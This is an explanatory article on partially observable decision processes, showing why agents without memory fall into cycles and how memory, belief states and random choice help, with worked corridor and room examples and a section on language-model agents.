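# Why agents without memory get stuck repeating themselves

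## What does it mean for an agent to have no memory?

Suppose a robot with no memory steers straight for its goal and turns aside whenever an obstacle blocks the way. If a U-shaped wall stands between it and the goal, with the open side facing the robot, the robot drives into the U, turns away at the back, heads for the goal again once the way ahead looks clear, and ends up in the same dead end. Its sensors give the same readings on every visit, so it makes the same moves each time.

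In control theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is any system that receives an observation of its surroundings at each step, such as a sensor reading, and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose. A memoryless policy depends only on the current observation, and an agent that follows one is called reactive. Reactive agents are simple and fast and do well on many tasks, but they respond the same way to situations that look alike, even when those situations need different actions.

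Agents built on large language models, the kind of text-predicting system behind chatbots, also repeat themselves. In these agents, the model works through a task by calling tools such as a search function or a command line. It normally reads a record of its earlier steps, so it is not memoryless in the way the robot is, though the record can have gaps. Comparing the two requires a common description of acting on incomplete information.

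### The standard model

That description is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which came out of operations research. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, illustrate it with a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, with a goal in cell 3. The corridor has an example of nearly every part of the model:

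- The states are the full conditions the world can be in. Here there are four, one for each cell the agent might occupy. The agent never sees the state directly, so it is a hidden state.
- The actions are what the agent can do, here a move east or a move west.
- The transition probabilities T(s, a, s′) give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. A move works with probability 0.9 and otherwise carries the agent the opposite way, so T(2, east, 3) = 0.9 and T(2, east, 1) = 0.1. A wall at either end keeps the agent where it is.
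- The observations come with probabilities O(s′, a, o), the chance of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The agent observes "goal" in cell 3 and "empty" in the other three cells.
- The rewards R(s, a) say what each action earns in each state. In an earlier version of the corridor, by Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, reaching the goal earns 1 and the agent then restarts in one of the other cells at random.
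- The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of its face value. The effect is the same as if the run had a one-in-ten chance of ending at every step.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent aims to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards. The model does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, since most do both. A robot that drives into a dead end loses time, but as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, it also learns where it is from the crash. A reactive robot cannot store that information.

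### Aliasing

In cell 2 the agent should go east and in cell 4 it should go west, yet both cells give the observation "empty". This is aliasing: two different hidden states give the same observation. The term comes from Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, who wrote of "perceptual aliasing" in a system that could attend to only a couple of toy blocks at a time. (They also used it for the reverse case, where one state of the world looks different depending on where the system directs its attention.)

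Aliasing does no harm to a finished policy if the same action is right in both states, but it can still spoil learning. Whitehead and Ballard set up a row of seven states leading to a goal, where moving right is always best, and made the third and sixth states look the same. Their program learned by estimating how much reward lay ahead of each state, and it gave the two lookalikes a single estimate between their true values. This made the third state look better than it was, so the program, which had started with the best policy, learned to turn back in the fourth state.

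When states that look identical need different actions, an agent without memory can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proved this in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, using a world with two identical-looking states and two actions, A and B. A is the right action in one state and B in the other. The right action earns R and moves the world to the other state, while the wrong action loses R and leaves the state unchanged. An agent that could see the state would earn R at every step. A deterministic memoryless agent always responds to the same observation with the same action, so it must always play A or always play B. At best, it earns R once and then loses R at every later step.

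### A ladder of policies

Policies differ in how much of the past they can use. The last column of the table applies them to the version of the corridor where moves always work and the agent is equally likely to start in cell 1, 2 or 4.

| Policy | Its action can depend on | Its action cannot depend on | Average moves to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic memoryless | the current observation | anything earlier | no finite average: some starts never reach it |
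| Stochastic memoryless | the current observation and a random draw with fixed probabilities | anything earlier, including its own last draw | 4, with a fair coin |
| Fixed window | the last few observations | anything older than the window | 2, with a window of three |
| Finite-state controller | the current observation and one of a fixed number of internal memory states | differences in the past that its memory states do not record | 2, with three memory states |
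| Full history or belief state | everything observed and done so far | the hidden state itself | 2 |

An agent that always goes east reaches the goal from cells 1 and 2, but from cell 4 it pushes against the east wall forever. An agent that always goes west can get stuck at the west wall in the same way. An agent that chooses its direction by coin toss at each step eventually gets out of every cell. Cassandra and colleagues computed the best policy, which goes east, east, west. The agent doesn't need to know which cell it is in, only its place in the pattern, and three memory states are enough to track that. A window of three observations also works, because it shows whether the agent left the goal one step ago, two steps ago or earlier (counting the start of the run as leaving the goal).

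In the two-state world of Singh and colleagues, choosing between A and B by coin toss raises the average reward from a steady loss to zero. Alternating A and B does far better, earning R at every step except perhaps the first. But alternating requires memory, because the agent has to know which action it took last, or at least whether the step number is odd or even.

A controller can need much less memory than a window when the right action depends on an event far in the past. *Learning Policies with External Memory*, by Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, describes a cart that shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point and cannot see whether it is loaded. If the track looks the same all along, a window has to be longer than the track. A controller needs only one bit, set at one end and cleared at the other, however long the track is. The paper places this bit outside the policy,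 as a mark that the agent can set, clear and see. The policy itself is memoryless, but the policy and the mark together have memory. Whether an agent "has memory" therefore depends partly on where one draws its boundary.

### Why a belief state is enough

A full history contains everything the agent could possibly use, but it grows at every step. A belief state condenses it into one probability for each hidden state. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into the new belief b′:

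b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum adds up the probabilities of all the ways of arriving in s′, the factor O weights that total by how likely the observation is in s′, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the corridor with unreliable moves, suppose an agent starts with belief 1/3 in each of cells 1, 2 and 4. It moves east and does not see the goal. It can be in cell 1 only if a move from cell 1 or cell 2 went wrong, which has probability 0.1 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.07. Cells 2 and 4 get 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3 each. Dividing by the total gives beliefs of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east without seeing the goal, the beliefs are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, and the agent has good reason to try west. A reactive agent would have no basis for changing direction, because its current observation has been "empty" every time.

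Nothing else in the history matters because, by the Markov property, the future depends on the past only through the present state. The past is useful to the agent only as evidence about that state, and the belief already contains all of that evidence. The agent can compute its next belief from just the present belief, the action and the new observation. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore give the same odds for everything that can happen next, whatever the agent does.

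The tiger problem from Cassandra and colleagues is a good example of this. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and a large reward behind the other, and the agent may listen, for a small penalty, before it opens one. Listening gives the correct side with probability 0.85. If the agent starts with no idea, one growl from the left raises its belief that the tiger is on the left to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.97. One growl from each side, in either order, leaves it at 0.5. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so six growls from the left and four from the right produce the same belief as two from the left.

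Storing only the most likely state is not enough, because an agent that treats its best guess as certain has no reason to listen again, or to ask for directions when it is lost. Computing the belief, however, requires a correct model of the world's transitions and observations.

### Where a language-model agent stands

A language model's weights, the numbers set by training, amount to its policy and normally stay fixed during a run. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists some exceptions, such as Titans, which has a memory module that keeps training while in use. The agent carries information from step to step in the text in its context window, which is all the model can read when it chooses its next action, and in any outside store, such as files or a database. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs the tool calls and assembles the text in the context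 window.

As long as the whole record fits into the context window, the agent has its full history, but this is not quite the same as having a belief state, an estimate of how likely each possible state of the world is. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, note that the belief is a function of the history, so a complete transcript contains all the information needed to work it out. But the model has to do this from raw text at every call, and two transcripts that justify the same belief can lead it to different actions because their wording or order differs. When a separate program computed the belief and the model saw only the result, the agent earned more reward on the tiger problem and on a simulated network attack. That program had a model of each environment, which a coding agent in an unfamiliar codebase lacks.

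When a long run outgrows the context window, the harness has to cut or summarise the history, which is called context compression. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes sliding windows, which keep the most recent turns and drop the rest, and rolling summaries, which repeatedly condense older turns. A sliding window puts the agent on the fixed-window rung. A rolling summary makes it something like a finite-state controller with the summary as its memory state, because the number of possible summaries of limited length is finite, though astronomical. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) expresses the loss of information as a change from P(s | h), the belief given the history h, to P(s | m), the belief given only the summary m. Two different histories that produce the same summary are aliased for the model, just as cells 2 and 4 are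 for the agent in the corridor.

An external store can hold information that is no longer in the context window, but the model has to retrieve it. *AtomMem* (2026) treats stored memory as part of the environment, which the agent observes only through actions such as reading. The cart's mark is also part of its environment, but the cart detects it at every step, while a note in a file has no effect until something brings it into the window.

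A language-model agent therefore lacks memory only of what has left its context window and its memory store does not return. It might still know its goal and the layout of the codebase but have no trace of the fix it tried an hour ago. For that fix, it is in the same position as the robot in the U. One difference is that language models usually draw their output at random from a probability distribution, so the agent is closer to a stochastic policy than a deterministic one and may happen to try something else.

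### When repetition is the right thing to do

An agent can be in a cycle without being stuck. A cycle means that the world and the agent have together returned to an earlier joint state, after which a deterministic system repeats forever. Such repetition can be useful. A guard robot that patrols the same route all night may be in a cycle if the night is quiet, and its owner wants it to keep patrolling. Programs also poll a server until a job finishes, and scripts try again after a dropped connection. Even the best policy in the corridor repeats east, east, west for as long as it runs.

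*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower test for tool-calling agents. A loop occurs only when the agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets the same observation back. In the paper's example, an agent counting clusters of servers searches three times for an unvisited server without marking the one it finds, so the search keeps returning the same coordinates.

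This definition works well where a tool gives a fixed answer until the agent changes something, because a repeat then adds no information. It is less reliable elsewhere. Two polls that both return "still running" count as a loop, though waiting may be the right choice. If listening were a tool call in the tiger problem, two growls from the left would also count as a loop, even though the second adds information. The coding agent OpenHands treats an agent as stuck only when the same action has returned the same observation four times in a row, but a slow job can easily outlast four polls.

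The belief state is a better way to distinguish sensible repetition from pointless repetition. Repeating an action makes sense if the world may have changed, if the result is partly random, or if the repetition itself earns reward, as on a patrol. For example, if a call fails, one such fault in ten is permanent, and each retry of a temporary fault succeeds half the time, then the probability that the fault is permanent is 0.47 after three failed retries and 0.88 after six. The first few retries are therefore sensible but the twentieth is not, even though the agent sees the same error message each time. To stop at the right point, the agent has to know roughly how many times it has already tried, which it cannot know without memory.

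## Why does a deterministic agent without memory end up in a cycle?

Suppose that the world is deterministic as well as the agent: the same action in the same state always has the same result, and the same state always gives the same observation. Write h(s) for the observation in state s, π(o) for the action the agent takes on observing o, and f(s, a) for the state that follows when it takes action a in state s. The next state is then

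F(s) = f(s, π(h(s)))

The agent has no memory, so nothing from earlier in the run can change F. The next state depends only on the present state.

If the world has n states, some state must recur within n steps, because the starting state and the n states after it make n + 1 in all. Suppose the same state occurs at steps i and j, with i before j. Each state s is followed by F(s), so sᵢ = sⱼ means that F(sᵢ) = F(sⱼ), and the next states are also the same. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the sequence of states from step i to step j repeats forever.

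The agent may take some steps before it enters the cycle. If it takes t such steps and the cycle is c steps long, it visits t + c different states before the first repeat, so t + c ≤ n. This also sets a deadline. An agent that reaches its goal cannot have visited any state twice on the way, because after a repeat it would have gone round forever. If it has not arrived after n − 1 steps, it never will. (The argument also covers an agent with a fixed number of memory states, but n then counts the joint states of world and memory.)

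### An example with five rooms

An agent starts in room 1 and must reach the exit, room 5. Every room except the exit has a red door and a blue door, and the agent can see only whether its current room is bright or dim.

| Room | What the agent sees | Red door leads to | Blue door leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bright | 2 | back into 1 |
| 2 | dim | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | bright | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | dim | 2 | 5 |
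| 5 | the exit | | |

An agent that always takes the red door visits rooms 1, 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4, 2 and so on. It takes one step before it enters the cycle, and the cycle is three steps long. The total of four is within the bound of five, and the agent never visits room 5.

Cycling would do no harm if the agent could see the room number. From any state with a route to the goal, the first move on a shortest route leads to a state one step closer. A policy that always makes such a move reaches the goal without visiting any state twice, because the distance falls at every step. The agent enters a cycle only after it arrives and either stays put or starts again. In the five rooms, this policy takes the red door in rooms 1, 2 and 3 and the blue door in room 4. Something similar is true when actions have random results. Singh and colleagues recall that every finite decision process with a visible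 state has an optimal policy that is both deterministic and memoryless.

The agent can't follow this policy because rooms 2 and 4 are both dim. It needs the red door in room 2 and the blue door in room 4, but it has to choose the same door in both. If it takes the blue door in dim rooms, it goes back and forth between rooms 1 and 2. If it takes the blue door in bright rooms, it never leaves room 1. No deterministic memoryless policy gets it out. Rooms 1 and 3 also look alike, but this isn't a problem because the red door is right in both.

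*Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) gives a similar example of an agent that leaves an office to find a printer. The agent may end up in either of two places that look like the same hall but require different moves to reach the printer. Any deterministic memoryless policy takes an infinite number of steps on average, because in some runs the agent never reaches the printer.

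### What two identical-looking states can cost

In the two-state world of Singh and colleagues, the right action earns R and switches the state, while the wrong one loses R and changes nothing. With discount factor γ, an agent that sees the state earns R/(1 − γ) in total. An agent that always plays the same action earns at most R − γR/(1 − γ), which is 2γR/(1 − γ) less.

The totals below use R = 1 and γ = 0.9. In a lucky start, the agent's first action happens to be right.

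| Policy | Lucky start | Unlucky start |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state | 10 | 10 |
| Alternates between A and B | 10 | 8 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0 on average | 0 on average |
| Always plays the same action | −8 | −10 |

Alternation recovers from a bad start because the wrong action leaves the state unchanged, so the agent's next action is the right one.

Singh and colleagues draw four facts from this world. They call a policy stationary if it uses the same rule at every step.

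- Confusing just two states can cost an arbitrarily large amount of reward.
- The best stationary stochastic policy can be arbitrarily better than the best stationary deterministic one.
- The best stationary stochastic policy can still be arbitrarily worse than the best policy for an agent that sees the state.
- The best policy may be non-stationary, as alternation is.

"Arbitrarily" sounds stronger than it is, since the proofs widen the gap by increasing R, and measuring reward in cents instead of dollars would do the same. The result per step is more informative, because the deterministic agent's reward goes from the best possible to the worst possible. The proof of the second fact also requires γ above 0.5, but only because it gives the deterministic agent a lucky start. If both starts are equally likely, the agent that flips a coin does better at any γ above zero.

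The coin has to be fair because an agent that plays A with probability p earns a long-run average reward of −(2p − 1)²R per step, which is zero at p = 0.5 and negative everywhere else. An agent that prefers A quickly leaves the state where A is right and then stays longer in the state where A is wrong.

Aliasing also makes it harder to say which policy is best. When an agent can observe the full state, one policy is best from every state. But in the four-cell corridor, always going east is best for an agent that starts in cell 1 or 2 and useless for one that starts in cell 4. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend judging policies by average reward per step, which does not depend on the starting state as long as every policy keeps visiting every state.

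### What weakens the result

The recurrence proof fails when the world is random, because the current state no longer determines the next one. In the corridor with unreliable moves, an agent that always goes east from cell 4 pushes against the wall until a move fails and takes it west into the goal, which takes ten tries on average. Faulty sensors can also free an agent, because a misreading makes it act differently in the same place.

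But a little noise may not help much. Singh and colleagues note that their facts still hold if the wrong action has a small probability ε of moving the world to the other state. If the agent still loses R for that action and always plays A, it loses R on an average of 1/ε steps for every step on which it earns R. With ε = 0.01, the agent is no longer in a strict cycle, but it averages about −0.98R per step, which is hardly better than the −R it would average without noise.

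An ending limits how much reward an agent can lose if the agent is sure to reach it. If the two-state world stopped after ten steps, an agent that always played the same action could lose at most 20R. If the world stopped at the first right action, an agent that always played A would finish at once from one state and never from the other. In some tasks, the agent can never return to an earlier state. In noughts and crosses, for example, every move fills a square. An agent without memory can still make mistakes in such a task, but it cannot get stuck in a cycle.

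Observations do not have to identify every state, as long as they separate the ones that matter. A standard test for this is a grid of 46 open cells and a goal, which Richard Sutton devised and Michael Littman later made partially observable. Crook and Hayes (2003), in *Learning in a State of Confusion*, describe a version where the agent sees only the eight squares around it. One of its observations occurs in three cells. North is right in one of them, south is right in another, and either will do in the third. The best memoryless policy goes north in all three, which means a detour from one. Its routes to the goal from all 46 starting cells total 416 steps, compared with 404 for an agent that knows its position. The wrong move adds few steps here because it still leads to the goal, whereas in the five rooms it leads back to where the agent has already been.

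An agent may also be able to avoid ambiguous states. Whitehead's Lion algorithm, as McCallum describes it, gives any state with inconsistent rewards such a low value that the agent never visits it again. It needs a deterministic world and a path to the goal that avoids all aliased states. The five rooms have no such path, since the only way out leads through both dim rooms. Another option is to let the agent look around. In the thesis *Learning in a State of Confusion*, Crook (2006) added actions that change what the agent sees. Agents could then learn to reach the goal in tasks where no deterministic memoryless policy had been able to.

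Agents without memory can do fairly well on many test problems. Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025) report in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* that Cohen and Parmentier's 2023 method for computing memoryless policies came within 20% of the best possible value on 60% of the problems in a large benchmark.

### How hard is it to find a good memoryless policy?

With k actions and m observations, there are kᵐ deterministic memoryless policies. Sutton's grid has 4 actions and 30 observations, which gives about 10¹⁸. In 1994 Littman proved that finding the best one is NP-hard in general. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011) report in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* that the yes-or-no version of the problem, deciding whether any deterministic memoryless policy meets a given performance target, is NP-complete. This means that a proposed policy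 can be checked quickly, by solving a system of linear equations, but every known method of finding one can take exponentially long in the worst case. If the agent sees the state, linear programming can find the best policy efficiently.

A proof in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) illustrates where the difficulty comes from. The problem is to decide whether an agent with little memory can reach its goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The proof turns a logical formula into a world. The formula has m clauses, such as "x or not y", that must all be true together. The world picks a clause at random and shows the agent its variables one at a time, without revealing which clause it picked. The agent answers "true" or "false" to each variable and reaches the goal as soon as an answer makes the clause true.

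An agent without memory must give x the same value in every clause, so a deterministic policy amounts to one assignment of truth values. If the assignment satisfies the whole formula, the agent always reaches the goal. Otherwise the agent fails with probability at least 1/m. Finding a perfect policy therefore means solving satisfiability, the classic NP-complete problem. The difficulty comes from having to use one answer in many situations, not from cycles, since this world never returns to an earlier state.

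Allowing random choice can make the search harder. Vlassis and colleagues studied an agent that observes nothing and can only repeat one action or draw its actions from fixed probabilities. The best single action is easy to find by trying each one, but finding the best probabilities is NP-hard. Planning with full memory is harder still, and when the run has no time limit, no algorithm can solve every case exactly.

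Practical methods therefore often stop at a policy that small changes cannot improve. The method of van Zuijlen and Antunes improves the policy one time step at a time. For each observation, it calculates how likely each hidden state is under the current policy, averages the value of each action over those states and picks the action with the highest average. With full observation, one could improve all the steps at once. With aliasing, a change at one step alters which states lie behind the observations at later steps, so the method has to recalculate after each change. The expected reward never falls, but the method can stop at a policy that is only locally optimal, meaning that no change at a single step would improve it. The policy may use a different rule at each step, so the agent needs a clock, which is a simple kind of memory.

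### Why one-step Q-learning misleads

Often the agent has no model of the world and has to learn from experience. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(x, a) of the discounted reward that follows when the agent observes x and takes action a. After each step, it moves this estimate part of the way towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(x′, a′)

where r is the reward the agent has just received and x′ is its next observation. The second term stands for everything still to come. This works if x′ identifies the state, but if several states give the observation x′, they all share one estimate.

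Singh and colleagues proved that Q-learning still converges if the agent explores with a fixed random policy. Each value it converges to is an average over the hidden states, weighted by how often the agent was in each one while exploring, so the result depends on how the agent explored. In the two-state world, if the agent plays A 80% of the time, it spends 80% of its steps in the state where B is right. B earns 0.6R on average and A loses 0.6R, so Q-learning gives B the higher estimate. But if the agent switches to always playing B, it loses R at nearly every step. If it keeps learning while it mostly plays B, A will soon have the higher estimate. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore mention that Q-learning can oscillate in simple worlds.

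The blended estimates can also lead to bad decisions even in states that the agent recognises. In Whitehead and Ballard's row of seven states, their program learned to turn back in such a state. Whitehead later wrote that one-step Q-learning could not learn the best policy for this row. Crook and Hayes ran it 100 times, gradually reducing the agent's random exploration to zero, and it learned the best policy in just over 65% of the runs. When the agent continued to explore 1% of the time, its policy kept switching between good and bad. One-step learning can therefore end up with a good policy under aliasing, but partly by luck and only if exploration stops.

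### Loch and Singh's reply

By the late 1990s, many researchers had concluded that ordinary reinforcement learning was useless when states are hidden. In *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, Loch and Singh objected that these negative results were for the worst case and covered only algorithms without eligibility traces.

An eligibility trace is a record of recent observations and actions. Loch and Singh used one in Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that updates its value estimates using the action the agent actually takes next instead of the one with the highest estimated value. Each time the agent acts, the algorithm marks that pair of observation and action, and the mark fades by a factor of γλ per step. When a reward is higher or lower than expected, the algorithm corrects the estimated values of all the marked pairs in proportion to their marks. A reward can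 therefore directly affect the estimates for the choices that led to it, even if an aliased observation lies in between. The trace is a form of memory, but the agent needs it only while learning, so the finished policy is memoryless.

They tried the method on four problems from earlier papers:

| Problem | Memoryless policy found by Sarsa(λ) | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton's grid | 416 steps in total | 404 with full observation |
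| Office with 89 states, unreliable moves and sensors | reaches the goal in 77% of trials | 58.6% for the most successful earlier method |
| Small grid where the agent sees only walls to its left and right | 0.024 reward per step | 0.12 with a belief state |
| Shuttle between two space stations | 1.02 reward per step | 1.81 with memory |

In Sutton's grid, 416 steps matches the optimum that Littman had found with a computationally intensive search. Loch and Singh checked all 4,096 memoryless policies for the small grid and all 243 for the shuttle, and confirmed that Sarsa(λ) had found the best one in each case. The office has too many policies to check.

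The method did what Loch and Singh claimed, but in the last two problems even the best memoryless policy is poor. The small grid has a penalty cell, and the agent has to go north in the cell next to it. The top left corner looks the same to the agent, so it goes north there too and bumps into the wall until a random slip carries it east. Each move has a 10% chance of slipping east, so this takes ten moves on average. When the agent could also use its previous observation, its reward rose to 0.112 per step. In the shuttle problem, using two previous observations raised it to 1.804. Loch and Singh suggest that most well-designed engineering problems may have good policies with little or no memory. In their own four problems, an agent can do without memory in two.

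The trace can be very short. In a follow-up paper, *The Effect of Eligibility Traces on Finding Optimal Memoryless Policies*, Loch cut it off after a set number of steps. Without a trace, the agent in Sutton's grid learned to reach the goal only from cells within seven steps of it. With a two-step trace, the agent matched the best known memoryless policy on all four problems. Loch tried to construct a problem that needed a longer trace but did not succeed.

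Crook and Hayes repeated the experiment on Sutton's grid with 100 runs per method, and their results are less clear-cut. The trace made learning on this grid much faster and the successful policies better, but it made cycles rarer only for Sarsa. Sarsa(λ), which uses a trace, found the best memoryless policy in 80 runs. In the other 20, its final policy failed to reach the goal from at least one cell, which in a deterministic grid means the agent was stuck in a cycle. Without a trace, Sarsa never found the best policy, and its final policy failed from some cell in 36 runs. Q-learning failed from some cell in 30 runs with a trace and 19 without, although it found the best policy in 48 runs with a trace and in none without.

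Loch and Singh had no proof that their method works in general, and Crook's thesis describes a counterexample by Perkins in which Sarsa(λ) may never settle on a policy, whatever the value of λ. *Action Value Based Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (Perkins, 2001) proposes a different algorithm, which evaluates each choice by the rewards of complete runs. Only locally optimal policies are stable under this algorithm, but such a policy can still contain a cycle. Crook shows a locally optimal policy for Sutton's grid that never reaches the goal from some cells.

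## When does random choice break the cycle, and what does it cost?

We can calculate exactly how much random choice helps in a small corridor from a standard textbook. The agent starts in the first of three identical-looking cells in a row, and the goal lies just beyond the third. In the first and third cells, the actions "left" and "right" move the agent in those directions, except that "left" has no effect in the first cell. In the middle cell the actions are reversed, so "right" takes the agent back to the first cell and "left" takes it on to the third.

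An agent that always goes right moves back and forth between the first two cells forever. An agent that always goes left never leaves the first. Suppose instead that the agent goes right with probability p at every step, and write E₁, E₂ and E₃ for the average number of steps to the goal from each cell. Each average is one step plus the average from wherever that step leads:

E₁ = 1 + pE₂ + (1 − p)E₁

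E₂ = 1 + pE₁ + (1 − p)E₃

E₃ = 1 + (1 − p)E₂

The first equation gives E₁ = E₂ + 1/p. Putting this and the third equation into the second gives E₂ = (3 − p)/(p(1 − p)), and therefore

E₁ = (4 − 2p)/(p(1 − p))

| Policy | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|
| Always right, or always left | never arrives |
| Right with probability 0.05 | 82 |
| Right with probability 0.95 | 44 |
| Fair coin | 12 |
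| Right with probability 2 − √2, about 0.59 | 11.7 |
| Counts its steps and goes right, left, right | 3 |

The best probability of choosing "right" is a little above one half because "right" is the correct move in two of the three cells. A fair coin is only about 0.3 steps slower, but a nearly deterministic policy is slow because p(1 − p) is close to zero. Even the best random policy takes almost four times as long as an agent that counts its steps.

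The 95% policy is in the table because common learning methods produce it. A Q-learning agent usually takes the action with the higher estimated value, but it may explore by choosing at random on, say, 10% of steps. Half of those random choices are also the higher-valued action, so the agent takes that action 95% of the time. Such an agent can only end up with the 44-step policy or the 82-step policy. To do better, a method has to adjust the action probabilities themselves.

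### What escape requires

An agent that chooses randomly is certain to reach its goal eventually if, from every state it can enter, its policy gives it some chance of getting there. Otherwise, it may enter a state from which it can never reach the goal.

The condition is enough in a world with a finite number of states, n. A route to the goal need not visit any state twice, so from every reachable state the agent has some chance of arriving within n − 1 steps. Let q be the smallest of these chances. Whatever has happened so far, the agent arrives during the next n − 1 steps with probability at least q. The probability that it has not arrived after k such stretches is therefore at most (1 − q)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows. The average time to arrive is at most (n − 1)/q steps. For a fair coin in the corridor, q is 1/8 and the bound is 24 steps, twice the true average.

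The randomness can come from the policy, as when a language model samples its output, or from the world, as when a robot's wheels slip. If a policy gives every action some probability under every observation, the condition holds whenever the world has no traps, which are states from which no sequence of actions leads to the goal.

But the agent can choose at random in only some of the rooms. In the five rooms of the previous section, the red door is right in both bright rooms, and the right door differs only among the dim rooms. The shortest route from room 1 to the exit takes 4 moves. An agent that tosses a coin in every room takes 24 moves on average, while one that always takes the red door in bright rooms and tosses a coin only in dim ones takes 11.

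The argument also depends on the world being finite, because otherwise there may be no smallest q above zero. On an endless line or an endless flat grid, a random walk reaches every point with probability 1, but the average time is infinite. In three or more dimensions, it may never reach a given point at all. Cohen, Emek and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring an Infinite Space with Finite Memory Scouts*, recall these classic results and prove that any lone searcher with a fixed amount of internal memory still takes infinitely long on average to reach some point, even on the line. Two searchers that can communicate when they meet are enough to make the average time finite on the line, and three are enough on the flat grid.

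### How long escape takes

Escape can be certain and still take far too long. How long depends mostly on what a wrong move costs.

In the mildest case, every move can be undone. Suppose n places are joined by m two-way links, and an agent with no map or record of where it has been chooses among the available links with equal probability at each step. Wherever it starts, it takes at most 2m(n − 1) steps on average to visit every place. Chandra, Raghavan and colleagues (1997), in *The Electrical Resistance of a Graph Captures Its Commute and Cover Times*, credit this bound to a 1979 paper by Aleliunas and colleagues.

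Lee (2019), in *Random walks on graphs and electrical networks*, gives a short proof that treats every link as a one-ohm resistor. The average time for a round trip between two places is exactly 2m times the electrical resistance between them. Between neighbours the resistance is at most 1, so a round trip takes at most 2m steps on average. Some set of n − 1 links connects all the places without forming a ring. A tour that follows each of these links once in each direction visits every place and is made up of n − 1 round trips between neighbours.

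In a line of 100 places, the agent takes an average of 99², or 9,801, steps to get from one end to the other. It spends most of this time undoing its own progress. Chandra and colleagues point out that adding links can make the trip longer. If the first 50 places in the line are all linked to one another, the trip to the far end takes about 125,000 steps. The agent can leave this cluster only through one place, which has 49 links back into the cluster and one link onwards, so it keeps going back in. If all 100 places are linked to one another, the agent reaches any given place in 99 steps on average.

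Times are much worse when a wrong move throws away all progress. Suppose that the agent has to make 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions, and that every mistake sends it back to the start, like a lock that clears the entry after a wrong digit. Let Eₖ be the average number of coin tosses needed for k correct choices in a row. The agent first needs k − 1 in a row and then one more toss, and half the time that toss sends it back to the beginning. So

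Eₖ = Eₖ₋₁ + 1 + ½Eₖ, which gives Eₖ = 2Eₖ₋₁ + 2 = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2

A lock with 20 choices takes 2,097,150 tosses on average, and about one run in twenty takes more than three times as long. A line with 20 links has as many places as the lock but takes 400 steps on average. The 2m(n − 1) bound does not cover the lock because the lock's resets work in only one direction. One mistake takes the agent from the nineteenth position to the start, but no single move takes it back.

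The number of steps also depends on whether the lookalike positions need different actions. If all 20 correct choices were the same action, an agent that took it 95% of the time would get through in about 36 steps. If ten positions need one action and ten need the other, and the agent can't tell them apart, no fixed probability does much better than a fair coin. An agent that knows the sequence and can count its steps needs 20.

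A learning agent can face a similar delay before it first finds the goal, because it has no rewards to guide it. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, note that earlier work had found exponential search times even in deterministic worlds. They proved that a simple change, such as a small penalty for every action, makes the problem tractable. With a penalty, the estimated value of an action falls each time the agent tries it without success, which steers the agent towards actions it has tried less. The table of estimates then serves as a memory of the search. This relies on the agent being able to tell states apart, since states that look alike share their estimates.

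### Learning the probabilities

The examples so far assume that someone has worked out good probabilities in advance. Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, proposed a way to learn them from experience. For each pair of observation and action, their algorithm averages the rewards that follow, measured against the agent's average reward per step. It then shifts a little probability towards actions that did better than the average for that observation. They proved that a small enough shift raises the average reward per step. When no action is better than average under any observation, the algorithm has reached a local maximum, which may not be the best policy overall.

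The proposal included no experiments. Williams and Singh tested a modified version of the algorithm in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies* (1998). Their version kept every probability at 0.02 or above during learning so that the agent never stopped exploring.

| Problem | Best deterministic memoryless policy | Learned stochastic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Two-state world | −1 per step | close to 0 |
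| Scissors-paper-stone with two extra moves, glass and water | −1 per step | close to 0 |
| Small grid with a penalty cell | 0.024 per step | 0.047 per step |
| Queue with three servers | places 87% of jobs | places 95% of jobs |

In the two-state world, the agent started with a 90% preference for one action and ended up choosing each action close to half the time, which is the best memoryless policy there. In the game, the opponent tracks how often the agent has played each move and plays the best reply. The only safe strategy is to play stone and water a third of the time each and the other three moves a ninth of the time each. After 50,000 rounds, every probability the agent had learned was within one percentage point of these values.

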